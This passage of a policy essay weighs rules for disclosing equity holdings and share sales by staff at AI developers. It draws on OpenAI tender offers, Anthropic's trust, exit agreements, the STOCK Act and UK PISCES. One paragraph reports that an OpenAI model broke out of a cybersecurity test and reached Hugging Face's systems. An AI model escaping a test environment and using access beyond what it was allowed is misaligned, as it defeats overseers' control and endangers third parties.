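Staff well below the top can also have a conflict of interest. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. Someone in that kind of job may notice a reason to hold back a release, and would lose money by acting on it if they were paid partly in shares.

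Advisers to government may have a financial stake in AI developers through their families. When Holden Karnofsky left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2024 to study AI risk at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Commenting on Karnofsky's *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, the researcher Adam Scholl suggested that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Scholl asked whether he was doing anything about this, such as selling the shares.

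Scholl proposed a sale as the remedy. Karnofsky replied that Amodei had no plans to sell all her shares. He wrote that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that nobody would think him impartial even if she sold them, because he would still be married to Anthropic's president. He also said that the policies he favoured would mostly lower the value of the shares. Fortune (2025) later reported that he had joined Anthropic and was working on its responsible scaling policy, which ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models might become.

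Karnofsky's answer illustrates a limit of any financial register. People can care about a company's success because their spouse or friends work there, or because of their own career. Someone who has promised their shares to charity may still want the price to rise, because that would make the gift larger. Money still matters, but a person with no shares isn't necessarily neutral.

Anthropic has gone furthest towards removing financial interests from one part of its governance. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, and Anthropic's listing papers describe the trustees as "financially disinterested". Anthropic explained when former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee that trustees own no shares, get no part of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. In its original account of the trust, in 2023, Anthropic argued that companies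 often pay directors in shares to make them think like shareholders, but that a developer of powerful AI may impose risks on people who own no shares and have no contract with it.

The rule covers the trustees but not all the directors, since the Amodeis and Liddell own shares. The 2023 account also describes provisions that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. So the holdings of people the rule doesn't cover still matter. Form 4 probably wouldn't help anyone check the trustees' finances, because the trustees are neither officers nor directors of the company.

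Outside organisations that test models have begun to write rules about equity. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars people with a financial interest in a company from taking part in evaluating it. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, discloses in its reports any conflicts of interest it couldn't remove. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

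Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lead auditor should own no direct equity in the company under review, and everyone else involved should disclose theirs. They also suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. They would not exclude all shareholders, because many qualified experts used to work at a developer and still own its shares. They recognise that a former employee can't quickly sell shares in a private company. A tester who left OpenAI in November 2025, just after that year's offer closed, might have had to wait until the following August for a chance to sell their shares and end the conflict of interest.

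This proposal is the nearest existing model for disclosing stakes at AI developers, but it covers holdings rather than sales. Oddly, it would require a contractor who tests a model for two weeks to declare any shares in its developer, but not an employee who tests the same model all year.

### Could a sale warn the public?

A share sale can reveal a hidden safety problem only if the seller knows about the problem, expects it to lower the share price, and is able and willing to sell before it becomes public. An outsider must then pick that sale out from all the others.

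Suppose 20 employees know about a serious fault. If 30% of them expect it to hurt the share price, half of those can sell in time, and a fifth of those sell because of the fault, the expected number of informed sellers is 0.6. OpenAI's October 2025 offer had more than 600 sellers. The percentages are invented, but doubling all three would still give only about five informed sellers, less than 1% of the sellers in that offer.

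Selling equity because of a fault important enough to move the share price is normally insider trading, so the law makes such sales rarer. Careful employees won't sell, and developers' lawyers will try to stop the others. A published record of sales would therefore miss the staff who understood the problem and obeyed the law.

Safety problems also don't always cost a company money. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the episode as an example of a danger that staff might want to report. That August, OpenAI bought back staff shares at the same valuation as in March, so an employee who had foreseen the incident would have gained nothing obvious by selling early. However, OpenAI set that price,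 so it is weak evidence of what investors thought.

No known staff sale has served as a warning. The best-known recent warning came from Jacob Coxon, whose post about the dangers of AI had more than 115 million views. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had none to sell. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. His concern was where the pressure to race would lead, which investors could already read about.

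Even so, Coxon's finances affected how people judged his warning. A commentator in Fortune (2026) thought that giving up the shares protected him from accusations of self-interest. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and a competitor of Anthropic. That would matter if he had criticised only Anthropic, but his warning was about the whole industry. Here, too, knowing what someone holds is more useful than knowing what they sold.

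### Equity and the freedom to speak

Equity can also keep staff from giving a warning. For years OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, traces the practice to 2017.

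Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. On 11 May he confirmed online that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. The press estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. On 17 May the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours.

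Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to vested equity, although Vox reported that he and other leaders had signed off on it. OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement and released people who had already signed, unless OpenAI had made a matching promise not to criticise them. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Anthropic dropped similar terms that summer.

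Form 4s from every employee would not have exposed this arrangement, because it did not require anyone to buy or sell anything. Outsiders needed to see the conditions attached to the equity, which a single published copy of the exit agreement would have shown them.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that developers still have this kind of power over staff, because employees often depend on company-run tender offers to sell their shares. They want Congress to amend the pending AI whistleblower bills to define taking back equity as illegal retaliation. Co-author Karl Koch founded AIWI, so the two sources are not independent.

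Selling shares may make an employee freer to speak. Someone who plans to criticise the company might sell as many shares as possible first, to have less to lose. That sale would be connected to a safety concern even if the seller expected the price to rise. But on a form it would look like any other sale, and reporters could easily spoil the plan by asking about it too soon.

### Crime and espionage

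The most serious objection to publishing names is that it could put people in danger. Criminals target people whose wealth they know about. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom. A staff Form 4 would show strangers who had just received $30 million in cash, and when.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that executives' trades have been online since 2003 and that a form can give the company's address instead of the seller's home address. Equity also averages almost $44 million per Anthropic employee, so a name and job on a professional networking site may be enough to attract criminals even without disclosure.

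That reply is only partly convincing. A filing would let readers tell a founder's first hire from someone who joined last month, which an average doesn't. Shares that the owner can't transfer are also much less useful to a kidnapper than the money from selling them. And senior executives may have company-paid guards, while an engineer probably has none.

Foreign intelligence services could use a complete set of filings with job titles as a directory of a developer's staff, including people who can reach its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The filings might also point to employees with a sudden need for money. Many staff already publish papers under their own names, so the directory would add less than it seems, but the financial details would be new. Congress took similar fears seriously in 2013, when it dropped plans to put many officials' finances online.

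These objections apply to publishing individual records. They are much weaker against publishing a company-wide total, which doesn't identify anyone, or against giving the records only to a regulator, as long as the regulator keeps them secure.

### Misreadings, and pressure not to sell

Ordinary sales would also cause false alarms. The headline about Anthropic's founders "cashing out" got the order of events wrong, even though the sellers were seven well-known people and investors could read about the sale beforehand. With thousands of employees filing, someone would be selling in any week that went badly for their company. If a safety researcher sold shares to buy a house the day before a colleague resigned in protest, people could hold the coincidence against the researcher for years.

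More detail can correct mistakes as well as cause them. Readers could check the claim about the founders because the filings gave a price and a date. For OpenAI's tender offers, they had only anonymous accounts. Disclosure works best as a correction when someone checks the details, which is more likely for a chief executive than for an unknown engineer.

Staff who expect such attention may decide not to sell. Companies have a reason to encourage that, because low take-up can be presented as a sign of confidence, as a source close to OpenAI's October 2025 sale did. If selling looks disloyal, an employee with most of their savings in one company will keep taking that risk. The effect on safety could be worse. In the earlier example, a disclosure rule that investors wanted for their own protection might lead Nora to keep all $50 million of shares to avoid worrying them, and so go into the release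 decision with a bigger conflict of interest.

Staff already face some of this pressure, because their employer sees every order in a tender offer. Regular sales under a trading plan would relieve some of it, since nobody can infer much from a sale that happens every March. But there is no direct evidence of how AI staff would respond to publicity. The closest thing to it is Babenko and Sen's suggestion that ordinary employees trade more freely on what they know because outsiders don't see their trades.

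### Rivals' recruiters

Filings would also help competitors. A company that wants to hire a researcher usually has to make up for the shares the researcher would lose by leaving. A form showing $50 million in unvested RSUs would tell a recruiter roughly what to offer, and one showing that a researcher had just sold nearly everything would suggest that the researcher had little equity left to lose. Developers already worry about losing staff to competitors. Reports linked OpenAI's 2025 sale to Meta's efforts to hire its researchers, and on the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether the company's newly rich staff would stay.

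If disclosure helped rivals recruit staff, it would harm the employer more than the public. Researchers are free to tell recruiters what they own, and they may get better offers when rivals know what they would give up by leaving, although a rival could also use the figure to avoid offering more than necessary. The risk of losing staff to rivals is a much weaker reason for secrecy than the danger to staff, and the details that recruiters want most, such as vesting dates and unvested shares, are of little use for detecting a suspicious sale.

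## Which disclosure rule would fit staff at AI developers?

Two rules together would probably fit best. The company would publish totals after each staff sale, and the few people who decide on releases and safety would publish roughly how much equity they own. Requiring a Form 4 from every seller would identify hundreds of people and still leave out anyone who kept their shares.

A disclosure rule for staff at AI developers must specify who reports, which events they report, how soon, and who may read the reports. Governments have made these choices very differently for politicians, civil servants and company directors.

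### Who reports?

Section 16 covers about ten people at a typical company. Congress considered a much broader rule for government in 2012, when it passed the Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act. The act confirmed that insider-trading law applies to members of Congress and other federal officials, and it made them report their trades. According to the National Academy of Public Administration's *The STOCK Act* (2013), the Senate's version would have put the finances of 300,000 executive-branch employees online, and the House cut the number to about 28,000. Even that may have been too many. The campaign group Public Citizen wanted officials' finances online, but it conceded in *Shame on Congress for repealing major provision of STOCK Act* that many of the 28,000 weren't senior.

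In the UK, a senior executive of a listed company who isn't on the board must still report trades if they regularly see inside information and can make decisions that affect the company's future. *Primary Market Bulletin 56*, published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, describes a breach by András Sebők, chief supply chain officer at the airline Wizz Air. He made 115 trades in its shares between April 2019 and November 2020 without notifying the company or the FCA, including 18 in periods when executives may trade only in exceptional circumstances. At an AI developer, the UK test would probably cover the head of research. It would leave out a tester who knows about a model's faults but has no say in what happens to it.

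If the aim is to find conflicts of interest, a person's duties matter more than their rank. US federal employees below the senior level file a confidential financial report, the Office of Government Ethics' Form 450, if they do work such as awarding contracts or regulating companies. A similar rule at an AI developer might cover anyone who can approve, delay or block a release, and anyone who signs off safety tests. The company would have to list these people, as it does its Section 16 officers. Someone outside the company would need to review the list, because the company could keep it short by giving a small committee formal authority over releases.

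### Which events?

A Form 4 covers one person's holdings in one company. Members of Congress must report any trade above $1,000 in any company's securities and also file a yearly statement of their assets, debts and outside positions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Limit Member of Congress Financial Activities* (2026). Members who never trade must still file the yearly statement. If OpenAI's leaders had filed similar statements, the public could have learned about Sam Altman's stake in Helion and Greg Brockman's outside investments without a trial.

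Lawmakers report the value of their trades in bands instead of exact amounts. The lowest band is $1,001 to $15,000 and the highest is anything over $50 million. The bands get wider as the amounts rise, so a sale of $1.1 million and one of $4.9 million fall in the same band.

Since 30 April 2026, the Senate has banned senators and their staff from trading prediction-market contracts, which are bets on future events. The House has no such rule. AI developers could write the same ban into their employment policies, which would be simpler than asking staff to report each bet.

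The closest parallel to OpenAI's tender offers is a British experiment called PISCES (the Private Intermittent Securities and Capital Exchange System). Since 2025 it has let approved platforms hold occasional trading events in private companies' shares, and it is due to end in June 2030. Under FCA rules, the company must give certain information to investors who may take part before each event, including every trade in its shares that a director made in the previous 12 months, with the director's name, the date, the price and the number of shares. The company must also disclose whether any director intends to buy or sell at the coming event, and roughly how much. Directors may add a reason.

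The company can't leave this item out, even though platforms may let it withhold most others in exceptional cases. But PISCES doesn't require a full list of what directors own. The company must name anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, and it reports directors' rights under staff share schemes only as a combined figure. A director who owns 20% of the company, hasn't traded and doesn't plan to could therefore keep the size of that stake private.

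The stated intentions may also prove wrong, since the company doesn't have to update them once the event begins. The FCA had proposed a second report after each event, showing what directors did, but dropped it to spare companies the work. Some respondents had objected that the same facts would appear before the next event anyway, but that disclosure looks back only 12 months. If a company held events in June 2026 and July 2027, the second disclosure would omit everything its directors had sold at the first event.

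Another approach is to make the company report the problem that a sale might hint at. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that listed companies report serious AI incidents on Form 8-K, the form for urgent news, and explain each year how they manage AI risks. They model this on a 2023 rule that gives companies four business days to report an important cyberattack. About two-thirds of the more than 7,800 existing 8-K filings about AI that they examined were overwhelmingly positive. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), a shorter version of the proposal, lists events that should make a company consider filing, such as an unusual rise in harmful outputs or in successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

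Neither version requires staff to report share sales, but incident reports would make records of sales more useful. If a developer announced on 20 June that it had found a serious fault on 3 June, readers could check who sold shares in between. Without the discovery date, they would have little idea which sales to look at. But companies would have to report only what matters to investors, so a danger with no effect on the business could stay hidden.

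### How soon?

A lawmaker must report a trade within 30 days of learning about it and no later than 45 days after the trade (Straus, 2022, testimony to a House committee). If a broker sells shares on 1 March and tells the lawmaker on 5 March, the report is due by 4 April. If the broker forgets to mention the sale, the report is still due by 15 April. A company insider would have to report the same sale in the first week of March.

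Under the Ethics in Government Act, the usual penalty for filing more than 30 days late is only $200, although deliberate concealment can bring much heavier penalties.

A bill now in Congress would require notice before a sale. An earlier version passed the House in July 2026 but fell short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate on 30 September. Democrats objected to its weak restrictions and an unrelated voter ID provision, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block bill to limit lawmakers' stock trades*. On 2 December the House cleared the way to consider a new version, as Griffiths (2026) reports in *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back*. The bill would bar lawmakers from buying individual shares but let them sell shares they already own if they announced each sale 7 to 14 days beforehand. The fine for a violation would be $2,000 or 10% of the trade, whichever is greater, plus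 any gain, so a $30 million sale would bring a fine of at least $3 million.

On a stock exchange, advance notice of an insider's sale lets other traders sell first and push the price down. A tender offer mostly avoids this problem because the price is fixed. The likelier danger is that staff would copy a colleague's decision. If they heard before the deadline that the head of safety planned to sell the maximum, many might do the same without any reason of their own.

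Fast reporting after the sale also matters less in a tender offer. Form 4's two-day deadline curbed backdating, but everyone who sells in a tender offer gets the same date and price. A report filed a month later would be almost as useful as one filed the same week, provided it came out before the next offer opened.

### Did the STOCK Act change how lawmakers trade?

Any advantage lawmakers may have had as investors had apparently disappeared before the Act was passed. *Detecting Information Channels in Congressional Trading via Temporal Graph Learning* (2026) reviews the earlier research. It reports that Ziobrowski and colleagues found abnormal returns of about 12% a year in the 1990s, but that Eggers and Hainmueller, using corrected data, found that lawmakers' portfolios did worse than a passive index between 2004 and 2008.

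In *Capital in the Capitol*, Chen and Sacerdote studied the trades of all members of Congress and their immediate families from 2012 to 2023, and found that these portfolios matched the market at best. Lawmakers tended to follow professional recommendations and the mood of small investors on social media. Because returns were already poor before 2012, these results don't show that disclosure made lawmakers behave better.

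In 2022 Sacerdote told the New York Times that some members of Congress could still be doing serious insider trading, even though members would on average have done better with index funds (reprinted in Dartmouth's *Bruce Sacerdote Quoted in NYTimes*, 2022). The most suspicious episode came at the start of the pandemic, when senators received a briefing on Covid-19 on 24 January 2020. *Relief Rally* (Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2020) found that the shares senators sold after the briefing went on to lag the market by 9%. However, the shares they bought in the same period also lagged, by 3%, which doesn't look like foresight.

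The public knew about those sales because of the Act. Senator Richard Burr's reports, for example, showed that he had sold between $628,000 and $1.72 million of shares on 13 February 2020, about a week before the market began to fall. The range is wide because he reported the value of each trade in a band. The Justice Department and the SEC investigated him but brought no charges. The reports gave investigators a starting point, and Form 4s have done about as much at companies.

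### Who may read the reports?

The STOCK Act originally required the government to put officials' reports online in a database that anyone could search, sort and download. Groups representing senior civil servants objected and sued. Congress postponed the plan and asked for a study of the risks. A five-person panel of the National Academy of Public Administration completed the study in March 2013.

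The panel concluded that online publication would endanger national security, law enforcement and individual safety. The Defense Department estimated that 30% of its staff who filed the public form worked in intelligence. The State Department warned that the reports would help criminals and foreign spies find employees who were rich or in financial trouble. Agencies also expected to lose staff. Those that hired many scientists, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health, gave examples of candidates who had turned down jobs because of the rule.

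The panel admitted that it had very little quantitative evidence that earlier disclosure had harmed anyone and relied mainly on interviews and expert opinion. The Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, called the case weak in *The STOCK Act and Security through Obscurity* (2013) and noted that "cyber" appeared 29 times in the panel's report.

The panel's other argument deserves more weight. The panel found that publishing the forms online would do little to help detect conflicts, because an agency's own ethics officials already compared each person's finances with their duties. An outsider who reads that an official owns shares in a drug company doesn't know whether the official's work affects that company. To judge whether a researcher at an AI developer has a conflict, readers would likewise need to know which models the researcher worked on, and the developer may have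 good reasons to keep that secret.

Both chambers passed the repeal without a recorded vote, according to the public radio station KVPR (2013), and it became *Public Law 113-7* (2013) on 15 April. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The STOCK Act, Insider Trading, and Public Financial Reporting by Federal Officials*, reports by members of Congress, candidates, the President, the Vice-President and certain Senate-confirmed officials still had to go online. Public Citizen complained that the repeal even exempted congressional staff. *The Amendment of the Stock Act and the Prices of Stocks* found that the shares most popular with members of Congress rose, so investors don't seem to have minded the repeal. That is weak evidence about disclosure, since members' own reports stayed online.

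Reports can be public without being online. Before the Act, anyone requesting an executive-branch official's report had to apply to the agency in writing, give their own name, address and occupation, and promise not to use the report for illegal, commercial or fundraising purposes. Officials could find out who had asked. A similar system for AI staff would let a journalist examine one person's holdings but make it much harder for a criminal to compile a list of the richest employees. A foreign intelligence service could still obtain reports through someone with a plausible name and occupation.

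Disclosure under PISCES is narrower still, since only investors entitled to take part in a trading event can see information about directors' trades. That may be enough to protect buyers, but it wouldn't help anyone else who worries about an unsafe release.

Employees file Form 450 only with their agency. They list their assets but don't have to give their value or report trades. An ethics official who finds a conflict can tell the employee to sell the asset or stay out of the decision. People with security clearances have further duties, because debts may make someone vulnerable to bribery, and unexplained money may mean they are already taking bribes. Holders of top-secret clearances, for example, must tell their security office about an unusual gain of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance. An AI developer could reasonably ask staff with access to its model weights to report such gains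 too.

For conflicts of interest, though, the government's method would be hard to apply at a private company. A federal agency can bar an official from owning shares in the companies they regulate. An AI developer pays its staff in its own shares, so if everyone with a stake had to stay out of a release decision, almost nobody could make it. The developer also already knows who owns its shares, at least while it is private. A confidential report would be useful only if it covered outside investments, or if it went to someone independent, such as a regulator or a trustee who owns no shares.

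### Three rules applied to October 2025

OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer shows how much the choice of rule matters. More than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of equity, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. The table compares what outsiders could have learned under three illustrative rules, none of which appears in a published proposal. The middle column is based on an assumed figure of 40 people who would have had to report.

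| Question | Form 4 from every seller | Named reports in bands | Company totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people reached the cap? | Yes | Only among the 40 | Yes |
| Did staff sell most of what they could? | No | No | Yes |
| Did a particular engineer sell? | Yes | Only if among the 40 | No |
| What does a safety chief who sold nothing own? | No | Yes, roughly | No |
| How many people would the reports name? | More than 600 | 40 | None |

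If every seller had been required to file a Form 4, the forms would have appeared by about 6 October, since the sale had closed by 2 October. Outsiders instead waited until May to learn how many people had reached the cap. Each form would have given the seller's name, the price, the amount sold and the amount left. Form 4 has a space for an officer's title, but a version for staff would also need the seller's department for readers to compare safety researchers with everyone else.

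This rule would have given outsiders the most detail about sellers but none about eligible staff who sold nothing. It would not have shown how much more the sellers who reached the cap wanted to sell. At half an hour per form, the paperwork would have taken about 300 hours, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The serious drawback is that the rule would have publicly named 75 people who had each just received $30 million.

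Requiring these reports by law would take new legislation, because Section 16 covers neither rank-and-file staff nor companies without a registered class of shares. OpenAI could do much the same by contract. Its equity can't be transferred without its consent, so it could make publication of the reports a condition of selling. This would also cover former employees, whom an ordinary staff policy doesn't bind. But if OpenAI failed to publish the reports, the public would have no right to demand them.

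Under this rule, directors and staff with authority over releases or safety would file a yearly statement of holdings and report each sale within 45 days. The reports would name the filer and give amounts in dollar ranges. Their October sales would have become public by mid-November. If the rule also covered outside investments, as the STOCK Act does, it would have revealed Altman's stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI.

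The STOCK Act's bands would need to change. The next table applies them to three of the invented employees from the earlier discussion of caps, assuming all three are on the list and own no other OpenAI equity.

| Employee | Sold | Kept | Reported sale | Reported holding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | $30 million | $1 million | $25–50 million | $500,001–$1 million |
| Eli | $30 million | $270 million | $25–50 million | Over $50 million |
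| Gus | $12 million | $288 million | $5–25 million | Over $50 million |

A reader could still see that Dana sold nearly everything and that Eli did not. But the top band is far too low for OpenAI, where a $51 million stake would look the same as Brockman's, which is worth almost $30 billion. Adding bands that start at $250 million, $1 billion and $10 billion would fix this without requiring exact figures.

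The rule would miss anyone without formal authority, which includes most of the people who build and test the models. If one of them sold shares in alarm, the rule would not require a report. The rule's strength is that it covers the people whose conflicts of interest could affect a release, including those who never sell.

Congress could impose such a duty by law. With SEC approval, Nasdaq could add it to its listing rules, which would cover Anthropic but not OpenAI. A developer could also promise to disclose these sales and write the requirement into the contracts of the people concerned. It could later drop the promise, but outsiders would at least notice when the reports stopped.

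Under a rule requiring company totals, OpenAI would have published how many people could sell, the most they could have sold under their personal caps, how much they did sell and how many reached the cap. It would have given the same figures separately for senior staff. The company already has every order, so it would not need to collect new information.

Disclosures under this rule would have shown whether staff who sold 64% of the authorized amount chose to keep the rest or sold nearly everything their personal caps allowed, which is the main question press reports left open.

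Separate figures for senior staff would also help, though they can mislead. Suppose 20 senior staff at OpenAI could have sold $600 million in total and sold $450 million, or 75%, while everyone else sold 63% of what they could. The higher figure might mean that 15 people sold the maximum and five sold nothing, or that all 20 sold $22.5 million each. Totals for very small groups can reveal too much. If only two safety leads could sell, up to $30 million each, and the company reported $60 million for them, readers would know that each had sold the maximum. A minimum group size of about ten would prevent this, but it would hide the groups that outsiders might most want to see.

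Readers couldn't use totals to identify any individual's conflict of interest, and because the company would be reporting on itself, someone else would need to check the numbers. The buyers in the October 2025 sale could have done so, since they were paying for the shares, and they could have made publication a term of the deal. The SEC already lets private companies run shorter buyback offers if they meet certain conditions, and it could add the publication of totals to those conditions. That requirement would have applied to OpenAI's August 2026 buyback if the company wanted the shorter period, but not to the October 2025 sale, because the buyers were outside investors.

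Totals of staff share sales are harder to produce at a listed developer, because the company may lose track of shares once employees move them to their own brokers. Anthropic could publish quarterly totals, or Nasdaq could require them, but the company would have to make employees keep their shares with a broker that reports sales back to it.
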